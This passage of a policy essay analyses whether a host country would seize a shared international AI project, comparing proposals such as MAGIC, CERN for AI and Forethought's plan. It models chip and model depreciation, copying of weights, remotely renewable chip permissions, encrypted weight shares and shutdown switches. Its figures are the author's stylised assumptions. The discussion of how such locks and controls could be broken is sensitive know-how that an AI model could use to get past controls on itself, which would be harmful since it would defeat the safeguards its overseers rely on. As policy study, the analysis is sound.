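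Investment treaties give investors little protection against missile attacks. They normally require the host country to take reasonable care to protect foreign property, but not to guarantee its safety. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay a Hong Kong company $460,000 for a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation by Sri Lanka's own security forces. Bahrain, by contrast, could argue that it did what it could against an attack from Iran. Of these three countries, only Bahrain has an investment treaty with the United States, and that treaty probably gives Amazon no claim for its damaged sites there.

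A treaty also gives the host no remedy if the supplier holds it up. G42's campus is in the UAE, so the United States would not breach a promise to protect Emirati investors in the United States if it stopped exporting chips. Most American treaties let a government act to protect its essential security interests. Washington would use this exception to defend an export ban, and a Gulf government could use it to defend taking over a data centre in wartime.

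Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", under which data in a foreign data centre would stay under American law. This would help settle who owns model weights stored there, but the host country would still control the site's guards.

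## What the argument implies for a shared international AI project

In the Gulf, the host and its chip suppliers are separate parties. Some researchers instead want states to build advanced AI in a project they own jointly. The project would still be on some member's territory, so at least one member would be the host and the others contributors. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but an agency that only set standards would have no chips or models for a member to take.

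### Where the proposals put the chips and models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single project with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) takes the European physics laboratory CERN as its starting point and estimates that the project would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers but too few chips to keep up alone. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes nine founding members, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes.

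| Proposal | Where the chips and models would be | What happens to a member that breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One high-security site in a neutral country, such as Singapore | The others stop its supply of advanced chips |
| CERN for AI | A central site for sensitive work, computing hubs in several countries | Loses its vote, access to sensitive technology or, at worst, its membership |
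| Bridge-power partnership | A few core sites, with computing spread among members | No rule proposed |
| Forethought's plan | Half in the United States, half in other founding members | The other founders can shut down the data centres, and the weights stay locked |

The country hosting MAGIC would have the world's only frontier AI project on its soil, and the other members would have promised not to run one. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss what happens if the host seizes it. The others could stop its chips, but they would also have to lift their own ban and restart elsewhere. A network of fewer than ten laboratories, which the proposal mentions as an alternative, would leave them something to restart from but would be somewhat less secure.

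Expelling a member from CERN for AI would cut that member off from new models and the common budget, though it would not recover a computing hub on the member's territory. Losing access matters because Petropoulos and colleagues expect AI chips to last four years on average, so the hub would need new ones.

Only Forethought's plan includes defences against the host country. They are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. American companies design most of the chips, so the other members could not threaten the United States by withholding them. They could withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, but existing factories would keep running on the machines they have, and the loss might take years to have an effect.

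The plan borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members could own the ground stations on their territory, while Intelsat owned the satellites. A government that seized its ground station would, like Nexperia's Chinese managers, have controlled only part of the chain, because the satellites were in orbit.

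The United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes and promised to renegotiate later. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. All parties had expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the members in effect wrote Vernon's obsolescing bargain into a treaty. A supplier that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise renegotiation. Forethought also leaves open how members could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive lead.

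### Three members and one seized project

Suppose three countries share a project. A supplies the chips, B provides the site and power, and C pays the bills and sends the researchers. B receives 30 per cent of the yield until it seizes everything. A then stops shipping chips, C recalls its staff and stops paying, and B runs what is left at 80 per cent of its former productivity.

The table shows the percentage of each asset's usefulness that B still has. Chips lose usefulness at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year if they only wear out and 35 per cent a year if newer chips overtake them. Because the rate applies continuously to what is left, the 35 per cent rate removes about 30 per cent in the first year. For a model that has to compete with newer ones, the table assumes that usefulness halves every four months, as in the Pentagon example.

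| What B holds | After one month | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, slow decay | 99 | 90 | 74 |
| Chips, fast decay | 97 | 70 | 35 |
| Model, used for B's own administration | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model, used against rivals | 84 | 13 | 0.2 |

In the first month, B loses almost nothing except some of the model's lead over rival models. After three years, a government that wanted a tool for its own offices still has most of the value of what it took, but if it wanted to compete, its chips are ageing and its model is too outdated to be useful.

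B also has to count the income it gave up. The next table shows B's total undiscounted receipts by each date, measured in years of the project's full yield at the time of the seizure.

| B's income so far | After one month | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized project, slow decay | 0.07 | 0.76 | 2.07 |
| Seized project, fast decay | 0.07 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
| 30% share, project stays the same size | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
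| 30% share, project grows 1.9-fold a year | 0.03 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

If the project would have stayed the same size without a seizure, B is still better off three years after seizing, even with fast decay. Its old share would take about seven years to overtake what it gained by seizing, or 24 years with slow decay, and few governments last that long.

The last row uses a projection by Abecassis and colleagues that the hardware cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, or 1.9-fold a year. They warn that their method is unreliable. If the project grew that fast and its yield grew with it, B's old share would overtake the seized income in a little under two years with fast decay and in about two and a half with slow decay. The speed of ageing then hardly matters, because B loses mainly from being unable to grow the project it seized.

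Growth protects the contributors only while C can pay for it. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a coalition of middle-sized democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier AI lab, a figure he calls an informed guess.

The seizure would also hurt A and C. They would still have the chip supply, the researchers and perhaps a copy of the model, but they would need about two years to build and connect a second site. B could offer to let them back in on worse terms, and they might accept. Thomas and Worrall found that any threat never to return has this weakness. The threat would be much easier to believe if a second site were already running in C's territory.

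### When one model might be enough

B may decide that it does not need a second model. If it believed the model it had taken would secure a lasting military or economic lead, it would not matter to B if chips failed to arrive in year three.

Even a small chance of such a lead could make seizure worthwhile for B. With fast decay and no growth, a patient B values its 30 per cent share more than seizure by 1.2 years of yield. A 5 per cent chance of an advantage worth 24 years of yield would cancel that difference. If B expected three years of 1.9-fold growth, the difference would be about 16 years of yield, and a 5 per cent chance would cancel it only if the advantage were worth more than 300 years of yield.

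So far there is little sign that one model can give a lasting lead. Leicht thinks that having a frontier model "helps for about three months" unless its owner can pay for the next. But he is describing a market where several companies release models a few months apart. MAGIC would abolish that market, so a host that seized MAGIC's model would at first have no close rival.

The lead might last in a situation Forethought describes, where AI research speeds itself up so much that a given amount of computing does a hundred thousand times more within a year. Governments that expected this would fear losing all power to whoever got there first, and would take risks that look absurd today. They might seize the project even if they were wrong about the technology, because they would act on what they believed at the time.

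### Copying instead of taking

If the model's weights are on B's territory, B's agents can copy them without seizing the site. A and C would then lose only their exclusive control of the model. The threat to stop deliveries does little to prevent copying because A and C may never find out about it.

Suppose B has a 10 per cent chance of being caught copying, and that A and C would then end the project. B would seize what was left, so it would lose the same 1.2 years of yield as before. Its expected loss from copying is a tenth of that, about six weeks of yield, so B gains on average if the copy is worth more to it than that.

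How much a leak matters depends on the model. A stolen commercial model gives the thief only a few months' advantage, but a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can still do so when it is years out of date, so ageing gives no protection. Hausenloy and colleagues give leaks and misuse as the reasons for MAGIC's strict security. They would keep the systems off the internet, divide the research among separate groups of scientists, and forbid staff to work on similar projects after leaving.

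Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part of them, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. B could then copy the stored file but not use it. But the chips need the unlocked weights to run the model, and some of those chips would be in B's building. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible", and nobody has shown that it is feasible for a model of this size when the host is hostile.

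### A seized system that helps build the next one

So far B has had to manage without C's researchers. If the seized model can do research, it might replace some of them. Leicht expects most workers at a frontier laboratory in 2027 to be AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. He thinks access to such agents would be the hardest part of recruiting for a new project, because Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. A government that seized a frontier model would have the agents without needing the developer's permission.

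In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its own AI research that Claude "leads", with people still supervising, had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI systems across the industry had begun to improve their successors.

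If a system leading 26 per cent of the research could supply 26 per cent of the progress that B would otherwise miss, which is a generous assumption, B's model would lose half its usefulness every 5.4 months instead of every four. A patient B would value it at a little over seven months of its present usefulness, up from five and a half. To stop the decline, the seized system would have to keep pace with everything A and C could still do, using chips that nobody was replacing.

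Other evidence from 2026 also counts against a loop that runs by itself:

- Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.
- Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.
- Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.
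- Epoch AI's index of model ability rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, close to the 14 or 15 a year it had been rising since 2024. A self-sustaining loop should have shown up as faster growth.

The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took six months, though, so these findings may not stay true for long. But a treaty that relied on the host's need for foreign researchers would have to last for decades. The members could track the share of research that AI leads and move the weights out of the host's reach before that share rose much further.

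### What an agreement to slow down would do

Several people who build frontier AI now want to build it more slowly. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace. Later that month OpenAI paused much of the training of its most capable models after a security incident. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments should set the pace.

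Whatever its merits for safety, a slowdown in AI development would make seizure more attractive because existing models and chips would stay useful for longer. The project would also grow less, so the host would give up less by leaving it. The table shows the smallest percentage of the yield that deters B from seizure under each assumption. The patient B discounts at 10 per cent a year and the impatient B at 50 per cent.

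| Project's expected future | Patient B, fast decay | Patient B, slow decay | Impatient B, fast decay | Impatient B, slow decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.9-fold a year for three years, then stays level | 3 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Stays level | 18 | 40 | 47 | 67 |

In the most extreme case, a slowdown would raise the patient host's threshold from 3 to 40 per cent, and B's 30 per cent share would no longer be enough. A milder outcome seems more likely, because a limit on large training runs would not stop chip companies from selling faster chips. If chips kept ageing quickly and only growth stopped, the threshold would be 18 per cent.

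The effect on models would be larger. If a model's usefulness against rivals halved every year instead of every four months, a patient B would value it at about 15 months of present use instead of five and a half. If development stopped completely, B would value it at ten years of present use.

*Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing so that the consortium can do its research without having to race. The cap removes most of the protection that members get from fast depreciation. If the host seized the project, the other members could still threaten to end the slowdown, so that the stolen model would become obsolete as fast as it would have without the cap. But they would have agreed to the slowdown because they thought racing was dangerous, so the host might doubt that they would carry out the threat.

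### Supplying the project a little at a time

The contributors can decide how much to leave on B's territory at any time. With fast decay, the stock there would never be worth more than about 1.6 times the latest delivery if A's deliveries grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 3.4 times if they were steady, like those planned in Abu Dhabi.

A could also build chips that stop working unless it renews their permission to run. The next table gives the smallest share of the yield, in per cent, that deters a patient B for different lengths of time the chips would run without renewal. It assumes the project does not grow.

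| Chips run without renewal for | Fast decay | Slow decay |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| One year | 6 | 7 |
| Three years | 13 | 18 |
| No limit | 18 | 40 |

The same figures are the lowest shares that A and C could force B to accept once it had paid for the site. If the site makes up as much of the total cost as in the Gulf example, B needs about 15 per cent of the yield to earn a normal return on the site. A three-year permission would give B a fallback near that level. Monthly renewal would give B almost no fallback, so it should insist that C either pay for the buildings and power lines or repay B for them before the chips arrive.

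The lock may fail, since B would have the chips and a strong reason to break the lock. Abecassis and colleagues think better hardware security could one day make it much harder for a data centre's owner to exploit its access to the machines, but they don't count on it.

C can make its staff renewable by lending them to the project. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* describes how scientists come to CERN for a period and then return to their home institutions. C can more easily recall researchers who have jobs waiting at home than people who have settled in B, and returning researchers bring what they learn back to C.

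B's engineers also learn from working beside them, which makes B harder to deter. Scientists who return home spread techniques to every member, which is desirable at CERN but not in a project with dangerous models. Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore give sensitive work to permanent teams at a central site, where C would find it harder to replace or recall people.

A member can also lose staff and technology through the ordinary sale of a company. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* gives the example of Silo, a Finnish AI company that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chip company AMD bought it.

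### The host's fear of being cut off

Each of these arrangements gives B a reason to fear A. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, because of worries about cybersecurity at home. Leicht argues that Washington did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. A country that joined a shared project to escape this risk would gain little if A could switch off the project's chips.

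Voting rules can remove some of the members' fear of being cut off. Under a two-thirds rule, A could not cut off B without C's agreement. But if any single founding member could use the shutdown switches in Forethought's plan, each could hold up all the others by threatening to use them. Votes inside the project also would not bind American export officials. This matters most for the bridge powers, whose plan assumes that companies in a non-member country will keep selling them chips.

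Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines and raw materials if Washington cuts off the chip supply. He calls this "a highly risky bet", since it would use up the members' best bargaining power on one project. A less drastic option is to store spare chips in C's territory, which would protect everyone against A for a year or two without adding to what B could seize.

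Dividing the project among several sites helps more than any lock. Suppose A, B and C each host a third of it and can each run their part alone, and B still receives 30 per cent of the whole. B needs only 6 per cent to be willing not to seize its site if decay is fast, and 13 per cent if it is slow. If A cuts off B, B still has a working data centre, and A and C have two between them. No member can take everything, though each can do the others some harm.

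Spreading the computing across several sites has drawbacks. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated computing to keep a small performance advantage, and more sites mean more places from which somebody could copy the weights. Members would also need to trust each other enough to exchange working copies.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a rival to these plans that would spread ownership across countries instead of buildings. Private companies would develop AGI with shareholders in many countries, partly to reduce the risk of expropriation. A host that seized such a company's assets would harm investors in all those countries, including its own citizens, much as Chile would have angered creditors on three continents by refusing to repay Kennecott's loan. The shareholders could demand compensation, and their governments could freeze the host's assets abroad,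 even if the seized chips had become worthless.
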